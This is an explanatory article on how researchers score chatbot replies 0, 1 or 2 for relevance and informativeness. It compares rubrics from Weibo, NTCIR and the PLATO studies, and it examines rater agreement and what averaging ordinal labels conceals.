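# Scoring chatbot responses 0, 1 or 2: how human ratings of relevance and informativeness are collected, averaged and interpreted

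## How do people score a chatbot's responses with 0, 1 and 2?

Researchers often test whether a new chatbot converses better than an old one by asking people to score replies from both. In the simplest version, a person reads a message and a chatbot's reply, then gives the reply 0, 1 or 2 points. A reply that does not fit the message gets 0, one that fits well and is informative gets 2, and anything in between gets 1. The researchers collect many scores, average them for each chatbot, and compare the averages.

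The *context* is the message, or the run of earlier turns, that a chatbot has to answer. A *rater* scores a single reply, called the *response*, using a *rubric*, the written rules for what earns 0, 1 or 2. The scale is mainly used to score *relevance*, which is how well the response fits the context, and *informativeness*, which is whether it adds anything to what the context already says. A response can have one without the other. For example, "Me too" fits thousands of contexts but adds almost nothing to any of them. Researchers call this a *generic response*, and early chatbots produced a great many.

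Researchers usually compare several systems at once. They choose a set of contexts and collect one response to each context from every system. They then mix the responses together and hide which system wrote which, so that a rater who expects the newest system to do best cannot favor it, even by accident.

### Why people do the scoring

Rating by hand is slow and costs money, and researchers in some neighboring fields do much less of it. In machine translation, they commonly use BLEU, a formula that measures how many words and short word sequences a computer's translation shares with a human translation. BLEU works tolerably well there because two good translations of a sentence tend to overlap, while two good replies to a message may not overlap at all.

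Wang, Lu and colleagues (2013), in *A Dataset for Research on Short-Text Conversation*, illustrated this with a post from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service. The person posting was watching the sunset from a balcony in Hawaii with a glass of wine. One reader asked for photos, another wanted to come along next time, a third told the person to stop showing off, and a fourth said they were stuck in an airport waiting for a delayed flight to Honolulu. All four replies are natural, but a formula that treated any one of them as the correct answer would count the others as wrong.

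*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) opens with an example in which someone suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply declines and asks for something more active, while the system's reply eagerly agrees and mentions a new film about Turing. The system's reply is sensible, but its BLEU score would be 0. The paper then compares nine automatic measures with human ratings of the same responses. On Twitter conversations, the best measure reached a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the human ratings (1 would mean that the measure and the people put the responses in the same order, 0 that the two orders are unrelated). On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, the researchers could not distinguish any of the nine correlations from zero. When they split the human raters at random into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at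 about 0.95 on both sets of conversations.

### The 2015 study

Shang, Lu and Li (2015), in *Neural Responding Machine for Short-Text Conversation*, appear to have been the first to score chatbot responses 0, 1 or 2 and compare systems by their average scores. Working at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab in Hong Kong, they deliberately limited each conversation to one Weibo post and one response. They rejected BLEU because nobody could write enough reference replies to cover all the suitable ones. They also rejected perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts a text, because it is a poor guide to whether a response sounds natural or is relevant to the post.

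Their test compared five systems. Three were variants of their own neural network, the Neural Responding Machine (NRM), trained on about 4.4 million pairs of Weibo posts and responses. NRM-glo compressed the whole post into a single summary before writing a response, NRM-loc picked out different parts of the post as it wrote, and NRM-hyb did both. The fourth system searched the 4.4 million pairs for an existing response that seemed to suit the new post. The fifth was a machine translation program that treated the response as a "translation" of the post.

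The researchers took 110 posts, each 6 to 22 Chinese words long, that were not in the training data. Five systems each supplied one response to every post. Five raters, each with at least three years' experience of using Weibo, scored the responses. The researchers pooled all 550 responses and shuffled them separately for each rater, so that a response's position in the list did not reveal which system produced it.

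They also told the raters to imagine that they had written the post themselves, and to judge whether the response was an appropriate and natural reply. This puts the rater in the place of the post's writer, who would notice at once if a reply missed the point, but it does not give the rater the writer's knowledge. A rater who imagines having written a post about a football match still does not know the score, and the rubric had to deal with such cases.

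### Three levels and five criteria

Shang and colleagues named the levels and defined them as follows:

- **Suitable (2):** the response is clearly an appropriate and natural reply to the post.
- **Neutral (1):** the response could be suitable, but only in a specific scenario.
- **Unsuitable (0):** it is hard or impossible to think of a scenario in which the response would be suitable.

Because these definitions are loose, raters also get five criteria: grammar and fluency, logic consistency, semantic relevance, scenario dependence, and generality. A rater can apply these in order. A response gets a 0 if it is not fluent and grammatical, is logically inconsistent with the post, or is about something else. It gets a 1 if it avoids these problems but fits only under some particular circumstance, or is so general that people could use it almost anywhere. A response that meets all five criteria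 gets a 2.

The researchers give the example of a post about a football match, whose author cannot believe there are always eight players in the Italian penalty area. They list five possible responses, each with the label it deserves.

| Response, in substance | Label | Deciding criterion |
|---|---|---|
| A big fan of Italy is waiting for the match to start | 0, unsuitable | Logic consistency: the post implies that the match is already under way |
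| Italian food is delicious | 0, unsuitable | Semantic relevance: the post is about football |
| "Unbelievable!" | 1, neutral | Generality: the reply fits, but it would fit countless other posts |
| Ha ha, still 0:0, no goal so far | 1, neutral | Scenario dependence: the reply fits only if the score really is 0:0 |
| This is exactly the Italian defensive style | 2, suitable | None: the response meets every criterion |

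A single score covers both relevance and informativeness. A response that is not relevant gets 0. A relevant but generic response gets at most 1, and this cap is the only way informativeness affects the score. The cap also applies to the remark about the 0:0 score, which is specific and lively but gets the same 1 as "Unbelievable!" because the rater cannot tell whether it is true. A score of 0 also covers different kinds of responses. A witty, relevant response with a grammatical slip gets 0 under the strict rule, and so does a remark about food.

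The middle level was the main change from earlier practice at the same laboratory. Wang and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2015 paper, had sorted responses into only two groups, suitable and unsuitable. They counted a response as suitable if a person could not tell it apart from one that a real user had written to that post. They used nearly the same football example, with England in place of Italy, and gave the "still 0:0" reply as an example of a relevant response. They admitted in a footnote that their criteria tended to favor short, general replies such as "Well said!", and they relied on a filter that had already removed most of the very short ones. The third level lets a rater score an acceptable but dull reply below a better one without calling it unsuitable.

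*Filter, Rank, and Transfer the Knowledge* (Jafarpour and Burges, 2010) describes an earlier three-way choice, in an online game built at Microsoft Research. Players saw a chatbot's proposed response and clicked to like it, dislike it or stay neutral. Jafarpour and Burges noted that players mostly chose neutral when the response was generic, which is close to what the 1 came to mean five years later. But they used the clicks to train their chatbot, and did not turn them into points or average them. Whether a player clicked neutral or dislike, the program adjusted itself and offered another response.

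### From labels to an average

Five raters and 110 posts give 550 labels for each system. Researchers can summarize these labels in two ways. The *score distribution* is the percentage of labels at each score. A single response has a distribution too. If three of its five raters choose 2 and the others choose 1, its labels are 60% 2s and 40% 1s. The *mean score* is the average of all the labels. Shang and colleagues published both, though their five raters often disagreed about individual responses.

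| System | Suitable (2) | Neutral (1) | Unsuitable (0) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRM-hyb | 39.3% | 37.1% | 23.6% | 1.156 |
| NRM-loc | 36.0% | 34.5% | 29.5% | 1.065 |
| Retrieval | 29.8% | 38.7% | 31.5% | 0.984 |
| NRM-glo | 34.0% | 28.9% | 37.1% | 0.969 |
| Machine translation | 5.6% | 20.0% | 74.4% | 0.313 |

The mean follows directly from the shares. Each 2 contributes two points, each 1 contributes one, and each 0 contributes nothing, so for NRM-hyb the sum is

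2 × 0.393 + 1 × 0.371 + 0 × 0.236 = 1.157,

or about 1.16. The published figure is 1.156, and the small gap comes from rounding the percentages. The same result comes out of the raw counts, which anyone can recover from the table: 39.3% of 550 labels is 216 twos and 37.1% is 204 ones, for a total of 636 points, and 636 divided by 550 is 1.156.

The mean can range from 0, when every label is "unsuitable", to 2. Raters can only give 0, 1 or 2 points, so a mean of 1.16 does not describe any particular response. NRM-hyb's most common label was 2, and almost a quarter of its labels were 0, so its mean of 1.16 does not imply that its typical response was a little better than neutral.

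The distribution of labels shows where a system's points came from. The translation program did badly because three quarters of its labels were 0s, mainly for errors of fluency and relevance. The retrieval system and NRM-glo had almost the same mean (the difference was not statistically significant) but with different mixes of labels. The retrieval system's responses were fluent because people had written them, but they were written in answer to other posts, and raters gave that system more 1s than any other. NRM-glo got more 2s than the retrieval system, but also more 0s.

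The distribution of labels also helps readers interpret headline claims. The researchers said in their abstract that NRM could generate correct and appropriate responses to over 75% of the input texts. The only figure in their results that fits is the 76.4% of NRM-hyb's labels that were 1 or 2, so "appropriate" here includes generic responses and responses that would suit the post only in a particular scenario. If only a 2 counts, the figure is 39.3%.

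### What kind of number a 0, 1 or 2 is

Averaging the labels assumes that the step from unsuitable to neutral is the same size as the step from neutral to suitable. The labels do have an order, from unsuitable (worst) to suitable (best). A scale that has only an order is an *ordinal scale*. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because they show that one runner beat another but not whether the gap was a second or a minute. On an *interval scale*, equal steps in the numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an example, since the rise from 10 to 11 degrees is the same size as the rise from 11 to 12.

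The rubric only ranks the levels, so the 0, 1, 2 scale is ordinal. Taking the mean treats it as an interval scale, with a neutral response worth exactly half as much as a suitable one. The definitions of the levels don't establish that. A neutral response might be nearly as bad as an irrelevant one because it is dull and ends the conversation, or nearly as good as a suitable one because it gives no offense.

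Webb, Benyon and colleagues had spaced their points differently in *Evaluating Human-Machine Conversation for Appropriateness*. They labeled each utterance in a spoken conversation with a tag, then converted the tags to points. An appropriate response from the system scored 2, a new initiative that moved the conversation along scored 3, an inappropriate utterance scored -1, and a silence where the user needed an answer scored -2. They also averaged the points for each system. They had taken the values from an earlier research group and said it was not clear that these were the best ones for the systems they were testing.

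In the 2015 study, the value given to a neutral response affects only the closest comparison in the ranking, between the retrieval system and NRM-glo. If a neutral response were worth 0.8 points instead of 1, the retrieval system's mean would fall to about 0.906 and NRM-glo's to about 0.911, and the two would change places. Their order reverses whenever a neutral response is worth less than about 0.85. NRM-hyb stays first, NRM-loc second and the translation program last for any neutral value between 0 and 2.

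The scale soon spread beyond Weibo posts. In *PLATO* (2019), Bao, He and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu asked crowd workers to give each response four scores from 0 to 2, for fluency, coherence, informativeness and overall quality. Wu, Wang and colleagues still used the scale in *Interpersonal Memory Matters* (2025) to rate chatbots that use large language models and steer a conversation back to topics from the user's earlier chats.

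## What do relevance and informativeness mean on this scale?

Researchers who adopted the 0, 1, 2 scale after 2015 have used it in two ways. Some have kept a single score for both qualities, so a response must be relevant before its content counts. Others have asked raters to score relevance and informativeness separately, each from 0 to 2. The same response can get quite different scores under the two designs, and a 1 is especially hard to interpret without the rubric.

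### One score for both qualities

Xing, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Topic Aware Neural Response Generation*, built a chatbot that was meant to avoid dull replies. If someone writes "my skin is so dry", they wanted it to suggest moisturizing rather than answer "me too". The program guessed the topic of a message and favored words that belong to that topic. Their rubric rewards the same thing:

- **2:** the response is relevant and natural, and also informative and interesting.
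- **1:** it could serve as a reply but is too universal, like "Yes, I see", "Me too" or "I don't know".
- **0:** it could not serve as a reply, because it is irrelevant or not fluent.

This rubric is looser than the 2015 one in one respect, because the "still 0:0" remark about the football match, which got a 1 in 2015, could get a 2 under it. Neither score fits a response that is specific and informative but not interesting, since it is too dull for a 2 and not universal enough for a 1. Raters have to decide how to score such responses themselves.

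Shang, Sakai and colleagues (2017), in *Overview of the NTCIR-13 Short Text Conversation Task*, wrote a tighter rule. NTCIR is a series of shared evaluations run from Japan, and 22 teams entered the Chinese part of this one. Raters again imagined that they had written the post, and checked each response for four properties:

- **Fluent:** it is acceptable as natural language.
- **Coherent:** it is logically connected to the post and on the same topic.
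- **Self-sufficient:** the rater can tell that it is appropriate from the post and the response alone.
- **Substantial:** it gives the post's author new information.

The rater then follows a short procedure:

1. If the response is not fluent, or not coherent, give it 0 and stop.
2. If it is both self-sufficient and substantial, give it 2.
3. Otherwise, give it 1.

The same rule fits in one line. Let F, C, S and N be 1 if the response is fluent, coherent, self-sufficient and substantial (N for "new"), and 0 if it is not. Then

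score = F × C × (1 + S × N).

Four yes-or-no properties can combine in 16 ways. Twelve of the combinations score 0, three score 1, and only one scores 2. A 2 therefore tells a reader exactly what the rater thought of the response, while a 0, as in the 2015 study, can have several causes. (One sentence elsewhere in the paper describes a 0 as "not self-sufficient and/or not substantial". That contradicts the procedure and is probably a slip, since the worked example follows the procedure.)

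The organizers had to revise the previous year's rule. That year's evaluation covered only systems that retrieve existing human comments, so fluency was not a concern. Once teams could also enter systems that write their own responses, the raters needed a fluency criterion. The organizers also made topical relevance part of coherence, because a response must be on the post's topic to be coherent with it, though an on-topic response can still make no sense as a reply.

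"Substantial" also replaced the 2015 criterion of generality, but the two differ. "Me too" fails both criteria, while a close paraphrase of the post fails only "substantial". It tells the post's author nothing new, but it isn't generic because it would fit hardly any other post.

### A separate score for each quality

The 2019 PLATO study scored the two qualities separately. Bao and colleagues defined coherence as relevance to the context plus consistency with it and with any background knowledge supplied. They described informativeness only as whether the response is informative, and did not say how to score a response that is full of information but unrelated to the conversation.

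Their results show that raters sometimes gave such responses credit for informativeness. One test used Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations in which two people with assigned profiles get to know each other. The baseline system, an older type of neural network, averaged 0.37 for coherence and 0.85 for informativeness. That is 37 points for coherence per 100 responses, so at most 37 responses can have scored above 0. Those 37 could earn at most 74 points for informativeness. The system earned 85, so at least 11 points came from responses that scored 0 for coherence. Since a response can earn at most 2 points, there must have been at least six of these in every 100.

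Bao, He and colleagues (2020), in *PLATO-2*, ruled this out. Their rubric spells out each level, in substance as follows.

| Score | Coherence | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unrelated to the context, merely repeats it, obviously conflicts with it, or seriously contradicts itself | Contains no information, merely repeats the context, or has a coherence score of 0 |
| 1 | Minor conflicts with the context or within the response | Factual errors, or conflicts with common sense |
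| 2 | Coherent with the context | Appropriate and correct information |

The last condition for an informativeness score of 0 makes sense for users, since a detailed answer doesn't help if it has nothing to do with what they said. But it ties the two scores together. Suppose half of a system's responses score 2 for coherence and half score 0, and a coin toss decides whether each coherent response gets 2 or 0 for informativeness. Across all the responses, the two scores still correlate at 0.58, because every incoherent response gets 0 for both. A researcher who saw only that correlation might conclude that relevant responses tend to be informative, even though the correlation comes entirely from the rubric.

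Raters also penalize repetition twice, giving a response that only repeats the context 0 for both coherence and informativeness.

The published averages are consistent with this. In the tests where PLATO-2 and the systems compared with it each chatted with itself, every system's average relevance and informativeness scores were within 0.05 of each other. In the 2019 study, the gap ranged from 0.07 to 0.55. The systems and conversations also differed between the studies, so the rule may explain only part of the change. In PLATO-2's tests on single responses, one gap reached 0.22 even with the rule.

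### What a 1 can mean

The middle level is where the rubrics differ most.

| Score | What earns a 1 |
|---|---|
| Single score, 2015 study | The response is too general, or suits only a particular scenario |
| Single score, Xing and colleagues | The response is usable but too universal |
| Single score, NTCIR-13 | The response fits, but adds nothing new or needs outside information to judge |
| Overall quality, PLATO | The response is "normal", between bad and good |
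| Coherence, PLATO-2 | The response has a minor inconsistency |
| Informativeness, PLATO-2 | The response contains a factual error or defies common sense |

Xing and colleagues use 1 for a response with too little content, but on PLATO-2's informativeness scale a 1 means the content is wrong. The wording of PLATO-2's scale has no level for a response that says something true but very little, so "Me too" is hard to score as 1. A rater who thinks it contains no information should give it 0, and a rater who counts agreement as a small piece of appropriate, correct information should give it 2.

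Researchers therefore cannot compare informativeness averages between two studies just because both use 0, 1 and 2. A system could raise its average on one rubric by being less vague and on another by making fewer mistakes. These aims can conflict, because a vague response has fewer details to get wrong.

### Five hard cases

Applying the rubrics to awkward responses brings out the differences. The scores below are what a rater would give by following the wording literally.

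| Response | Xing and colleagues | NTCIR-13 | PLATO-2 coherence | PLATO-2 informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Get well soon", to someone who has the flu | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 or 2 |
| The opening hours of the airport's luggage office, to someone who asked how long the train to the airport takes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "It's Japan's highest mountain, at 4,776 meters", to someone about to climb Mount Fuji (really 3,776 meters) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 if the rater notices, otherwise 2 |
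| "Still 0:0", to someone watching a football match | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 if true, 1 if false |
| A close paraphrase of the message | 1, as the nearest fit | 1 | 0 | 0 |

"Get well soon" is what most people would write, and a better short reply is hard to think of. It loses a point on both single-score rubrics because it carries no new information. Deducting the point is defensible if the researchers want to measure information, but then the score is a poor measure of how well the chatbot converses. In their own worked example, the NTCIR-13 organizers said that a widely used reply repeated the post's opinion but was still something the post's author wanted to see.

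The luggage office response is detailed but answers the wrong question. Three of the four scores in the table depend on whether the rater thinks it is relevant enough to count as a reply, and the fourth follows from the coherence score. A lenient rater might give it 1 for coherence because someone going to an airport may have luggage. The zero rule then doesn't apply, and because the information is correct, the response can score up to 2 for informativeness. Raters who differ by one point on coherence can therefore differ by two on informativeness.

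The football remark poses a different problem because the rater cannot check it. It therefore cannot get the top score under the NTCIR-13 rule. PLATO-2's rubric has no such rule, so the rater has to guess whether the remark is true or assume that it is.

### Specific but false

The error about Mount Fuji is the most worrying of these cases because a fluent chatbot easily produces responses like it. The response is on topic and specific, and it appears to tell the reader something new, so it can get full marks under either single-score rubric. Under the NTCIR-13 rule, raters judge whether the response gives new information, but the rule does not state that the information must be true. A strict rater might refuse to call the response self-sufficient without checking the height, but a true statement of the height would then lose a point too.

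*PLATO-XL* (Bao, He and colleagues, 2021) added a separate score for *hallucination*, its term for plausible statements that contain factual errors. The score is 0 if the response is factually correct and 1 if some details are wrong, so lower is better. The paper kept the old informativeness rubric, so an error counts against a response in both scores. It also gave a hallucination score of 1 to any response that scored 0 for both coherence and informativeness. An irrelevant response therefore counts as a hallucination even if it contains no false statement.

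The extra hallucination score still provided information that the informativeness score did not. In English conversations, PLATO-2 scored higher than Facebook's Blender chatbot on informativeness (1.732 to 1.692) but also hallucinated more (0.152 to 0.128). Blender's informativeness average was 0.308 points short of the maximum. Even if every response that raters flagged for hallucination had scored 0 for informativeness, that would explain only 2 × 0.128 = 0.256 of the missing points. Blender must have lost the rest for other reasons, such as saying nothing or repeating the context. The informativeness average combines these losses, so a reader cannot tell how much of a shortfall comes from empty responses and how much from false ones.

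A separate score helps only if raters notice the errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested this with news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. In their first experiment, one group of crowd workers checked 900 texts, most written by language models, for ten kinds of error, and another group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less.

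In their second experiment, the researchers told the models to write either assertively or cautiously, then compared the crowd workers' error labels with their own careful labels on a subset. The crowd workers missed some factual errors overall, and more when the text sounded confident. The texts were longer than typical chat replies, and the "expert" labels came from the researchers themselves, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But a confident false detail in a short reply poses the same problem for a rater who doesn't look it up.

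### Can raters tell the two qualities apart?

The rubrics assume that raters can judge relevance and informativeness independently. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, ran pilot surveys to see which questions about a response were worth asking. In each of two trials, 18 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk crowdsourcing site rated the same 40 responses to 10 Twitter conversations, using a scale of 1 to 5 for most questions. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

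| Question | Median kappa |
|---|---|
| How appropriate is the response overall? | 0.63 |
| How on-topic is it? | 0.57 |
| How common is it? (informativeness, second survey) | 0.31 |
| How specific is it to some context? (first survey) | 0.12 |
| How much background does the context require? (first survey) | 0.05 |

The workers agreed fairly well about whether a response was on topic, but they often gave it the same score for that as for overall appropriateness, and the two scores correlated at 0.72. Specificity scores might have added new information, but the workers barely agreed on them, even though the researchers had shown them examples of vague responses that were on topic and specific responses that were off topic.

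The researchers suspected that the word "specificity" was confusing people, so in the second survey they asked how common the response was and gave clearer examples. Agreement rose from 0.12 to 0.31. Because the examples changed too, the new wording may not account for the whole increase, but the rise shows that part of the earlier disagreement came from how the question was asked. The researchers concluded that the extra questions added too little to be worth asking, and in their main study they asked only about overall quality.

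The PLATO results from 2019 also suggest that raters who score "overall quality" are mainly scoring relevance, or whether the response fits. Across eight comparisons, each system's overall average was within 0.14 of its coherence average, while its informativeness average differed from the overall average by as much as 0.51.

Hosking and colleagues tested whether raters confuse one quality with another by showing them some responses under the wrong prompt. Raters marked the misplaced responses down for relevance, as they should. Raters also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these responses, even though factual accuracy doesn't depend on the prompt and the instructions told them to judge it in absolute terms. The researchers suspect that people quickly form an impression that a response is bad and then find faults to match it.

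One way to keep ratings of different criteria from influencing each other is to collect them separately. Novikova and colleagues reported in *RankME* (2018) that people can rate computer-generated text based on structured data on several distinct criteria. A later competition, described in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), used their approach. Crowd workers rated quality and naturalness in separate tasks. They saw the source data only when rating quality, so a missing fact could not make a sentence seem less natural. The organizers chose this arrangement to minimize the correlation between the two ratings.

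The method only partly carries over to chatbots. Researchers can hide the context while raters judge fluency or how common a response is, but not while they judge whether it adds something new, because raters then need to know what the context already says. "Informativeness" also has another meaning in this neighboring field. *Themis* (2024), a paper on automatic evaluation of generated text, lists RankME's rating question, which is whether the text provides all the useful information in the source data. That question is about completeness, and small talk has no source data to compare against.

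The best recent evidence that people can separate the two qualities comes from human conversation. Chen, Lau and Frermann (2026), in *CIG*, studied televised debates and community meetings. They defined "conversational information gain" as how far a remark advances the group's shared understanding of the topic. One version of their task asked for a single rating of this gain, from 1 to 4. Another asked for three ratings on the same scale:

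- **Novelty:** whether the remark is new, given what people have already said.
- **Relevance:** how directly it bears on the topic.
- **Implication scope:** how far it reaches beyond the speaker and the case at hand.

The researchers deliberately made novelty independent of relevance. For a debate about whether guns reduce crime, one of their examples of an irrelevant remark is that Seattle is a hard place to drive in. Such a remark would score 0 for informativeness under PLATO-2's rule, but it could still count as new under the researchers' definition.

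They then tried to predict the single rating from the three separate ones and the length of the remark. They compared models using AIC, a measure that rewards a good fit and penalizes extra predictors (lower is better). Leaving out novelty made AIC worse by 21.7 in the debates and 17.8 in the community meetings. Leaving out relevance made it worse by 3.6 and 37.0, and leaving out scope changed it by less than 1 in either setting. If novelty and relevance had measured the same thing, dropping either one would have barely changed AIC. Raters also agreed moderately on novelty, with scores of 0.51 in the debates and 0.58 in the meetings on a measure similar to kappa. Those scores are higher than any Lowe and colleagues got for informativeness, though the two studies used different measures and raters.

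These raters had advantages that most chatbot raters lack. They completed a tutorial and a screening test, and they could read a summary of the earlier discussion beside each remark. The researchers also dropped 10 of their 88 recruits for poor agreement with the others. People can apparently judge novelty and relevance separately under these conditions, but a crowd worker given a one-line definition may not.

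The same study offers some support for the single-score design. In an exploratory analysis, Chen and colleagues had the language model GPT-5 score individual claims on the three aspects, then tested ways of combining those scores to match the human rating of a whole remark. Taking the lowest of the three worked best. This resembles the NTCIR-13 rule, under which a response with any one failing cannot get the top score and novelty cannot make up for irrelevance.

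### What would show that two scores measure two things

Comparing scores across raters is a better test of whether they distinguish relevance from informativeness than correlating the two scores. If they do distinguish them, one rater's informativeness scores should match a second rater's informativeness scores more closely than they match the second rater's relevance scores. If they match both equally well, both scores probably reflect the raters' general opinion of the response. The correlation between relevance and informativeness is harder to interpret, because it can be high when better systems improve on both, as they may well do, and low when raters score carelessly.

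Researchers can also deliberately change one quality of a response and see which scores change. If they place the response under an unrelated message, as Hosking and colleagues did, its relevance score should fall, but a rating of how common the response is should stay the same. If they expand "Me too" into "Me too, my hands crack every winter", its informativeness score should rise and its relevance score should hardly change.

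The 2019 PLATO results contain an example of the second kind. On everyday conversations, two versions of the system averaged almost the same for coherence, 1.58 and 1.57, but 1.03 and 1.23 for informativeness. Raters apparently saw a difference in content that had little to do with relevance. However, the published agreement figure pools all the questions, so it does not show whether raters agreed about informativeness.

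Under PLATO-2's rubric, researchers would have to run these tests on responses with a coherence score of at least 1, because a response that scores 0 on coherence automatically gets 0 for informativeness.

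## What does the average score say, and what does it hide?

Once the raters have finished, each system has a collection of 0s, 1s and 2s, and its mean depends on only two facts about them. If p₂ is the share of labels that are 2 and p₁ is the share that are 1, then

mean = 2 × p₂ + p₁.

The mean can also be written as (p₁ + p₂) + p₂, which is the share of labels that are at least 1 plus the share that are 2. Under a rubric that reserves 1 for generic responses, a response gets its first point for being usable and its second for also being informative. The mean weights these two points equally. A system whose responses are all generic (all 1s) therefore has a mean of 1.00, and so does a system whose responses are half informative (2s) and half unusable (0s).

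### Nearly equal averages, different systems

Xing and colleagues published the shares for five systems but no means, so the means in the last column are calculated with the formula above. S2SA was a standard neural network of the time, and S2SA-MMI re-ranked that network's candidate responses to avoid generic ones. The other three systems used topic words. TopicConcat gave the network a single fixed summary of them, TopicAttention let it focus on different topic words as it generated a response, and TA-Seq2Seq also made topic words more likely to appear in the response.

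| System | 2 | 1 | 0 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2SA | 32.3% | 36.7% | 31.0% | 1.013 |
| S2SA-MMI | 33.1% | 34.8% | 32.1% | 1.010 |
| TopicConcat | 35.9% | 29.3% | 34.8% | 1.011 |
| TopicAttention | 42.3% | 27.6% | 30.0% | 1.122 |
| TA-Seq2Seq | 44.7% | 24.9% | 30.4% | 1.143 |

The first three means are within 0.003 of each other, but similar means can come from different mixes of labels. For every 1,000 labels, TopicConcat got 36 more 2s than S2SA, 74 fewer 1s and 38 more 0s. The extra 2s added 72 points and the missing 1s took away 74, which left TopicConcat two points behind. People would probably prefer TopicConcat if they are tired of replies like "me too", or S2SA if irrelevant replies annoy them more.

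The shares also helped the researchers work out what had gone wrong in two systems. TopicConcat and S2SA-MMI produced more bad responses than the other systems. The researchers attributed this to TopicConcat's fixed summary, which let irrelevant topic words into the responses, and to S2SA-MMI's re-ranking, which promoted good and bad responses alike. Neither problem could be identified from the systems' mean scores of 1.011 and 1.010.

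### What is a 1 worth?

S2SA and TopicConcat have almost the same mean score because a 1 counts exactly half as much as a 2. If a 1 is worth w points instead, and 0 and 2 keep their values, the mean becomes 2 × p₂ + w × p₁. Varying w between 0 and 2 produces every ranking of the systems that is possible when the three levels stay in order, because adding the same number to all three scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the ranking.

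TopicConcat has 3.6 percentage points more 2s than S2SA, which has 7.4 percentage points more 1s. If a 2 is worth 2 points and a 1 is worth w, the systems tie when 2 × 3.6 = w × 7.4, or w ≈ 0.97. The published percentages are rounded, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.95 to 1.00. Repeating this calculation for each pair among the three closest systems gives four possible rankings, depending on w.

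| Value of a 1 | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.84 | TopicConcat | S2SA-MMI | S2SA |
| 0.84 to 0.97 | TopicConcat | S2SA | S2SA-MMI |
| 0.97 to 1.02 | S2SA | TopicConcat | S2SA-MMI |
| Above about 1.02 | S2SA | S2SA-MMI | TopicConcat |

In the 2015 Weibo study, the retrieval system and NRM-glo change places at about 0.85, as noted earlier.

Researchers have used other values. NTCIR-12 converted its grades of 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 1 and 3 points, according to Shang and colleagues' overview of the next round, NTCIR-13. If the top score is rescaled to 2, a 1 is worth only two thirds of a point. With 0, 1 and 3 points, TopicConcat would beat S2SA by 1.370 to 1.336, and NRM-glo would beat the retrieval system by 1.309 to 1.281. The ordinary means rank both pairs in the opposite order. For NTCIR-13, the organizers added up three raters' labels and used the totals as points,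 which made the steps equal again.

Percentage improvements are even less reliable, because they also depend on where the scale starts. NRM-hyb's mean of 1.156 is 17% higher than the retrieval system's 0.984. If the researchers had numbered the same three levels 1, 2 and 3, the means would have been 2.156 and 1.984, and the improvement would have been 9%.

### A comparison that works for any spacing

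Some comparisons do not depend on w. System A has a higher mean than system B under every scoring that keeps the levels in order if A's share of 2s and its combined share of 1s and 2s are both at least as large as B's, and at least one of them is larger.

To see why, let the step from 0 to 1 be worth a points and the step from 1 to 2 be worth b points. The mean is then

a × (p₁ + p₂) + b × p₂.

Because a and b are both positive, a system that is ahead on one share and not behind on the other has the higher mean. If each system is ahead on one share, which one has the higher mean depends on the relative sizes of a and b.

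Economists call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. In *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?*, Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019) apply it to surveys in which people rate their own happiness, sometimes on just three levels. They point out that the order of two means stays the same under every rescoring that gives higher levels higher scores if and only if the condition holds.

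| Comparison | Share of 2s | Share of 1s and 2s | Higher mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRM-hyb and retrieval | 39.3% and 29.8% | 76.4% and 68.5% | NRM-hyb, for any spacing |
| NRM-glo and retrieval | 34.0% and 29.8% | 62.9% and 68.5% | Depends on the spacing |
| TA-Seq2Seq and S2SA | 44.7% and 32.3% | 69.6% and 69.0% | TA-Seq2Seq, for any spacing |
| TopicConcat and S2SA | 35.9% and 32.3% | 65.2% and 69.0% | Depends on the spacing |

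The check settles the order of nine of the ten pairs in the 2015 study and six of the ten in the study by Xing and colleagues. Three of the four unsettled pairs in the second study are the near-ties discussed above. The fourth is TA-Seq2Seq and TopicAttention, whose order reverses only if a 1 is worth more than about 1.8 points, almost as much as a 2. The check compares only the observed shares. A test of statistical significance would be needed to judge whether a lead of 0.6 percentage points, like TA-Seq2Seq's over S2SA, would hold up with new responses.

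Readers can run this check if researchers publish just two percentages per system. *NTCIR-12 Short Text Conversation (STC) Task*, by Shang, Sakai and colleagues, describes a Japanese version of the evaluation. Alongside their graded measures, its organizers reported how often the labels were 2 and how often they were 1 or 2.

### Ranks and medians

Another way to avoid choosing a spacing might be to count how often one system beats another. Shang and colleagues did this in 2015 with the Friedman test. When they compared two systems, the response a rater labeled higher got rank 1 and the other got rank 2, while tied responses got 1.5 each. NRM-glo came out slightly ahead of the retrieval system, with an average rank of 1.488 against 1.512 (lower is better), although the retrieval system had a slightly higher mean score. Neither difference was close to significant, but it is still odd that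 the same labels put a different system ahead on each measure.

The average ranks and the mean scores disagree because ranks ignore the size of a win, while the mean counts a two-point win (a 2 against a 0) twice as heavily as a one-point win. Each system had 550 labels, so those average ranks mean that NRM-glo won 13 more comparisons than it lost. Yet its total score was 8 points lower than the retrieval system's. The retrieval system must therefore have had 21 more two-point wins than NRM-glo, and NRM-glo must have had 34 more one-point wins.

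*Ordinal data* (2025), a statistician's blog post, argues that ranks are numerical scores too. A rank test gives the same answer however the researchers number the levels, but only because it replaces their numbers with ranks. The post concludes that anyone who takes ordinal data seriously must either assume that one distribution dominates the other or accept that many comparisons have no answer.

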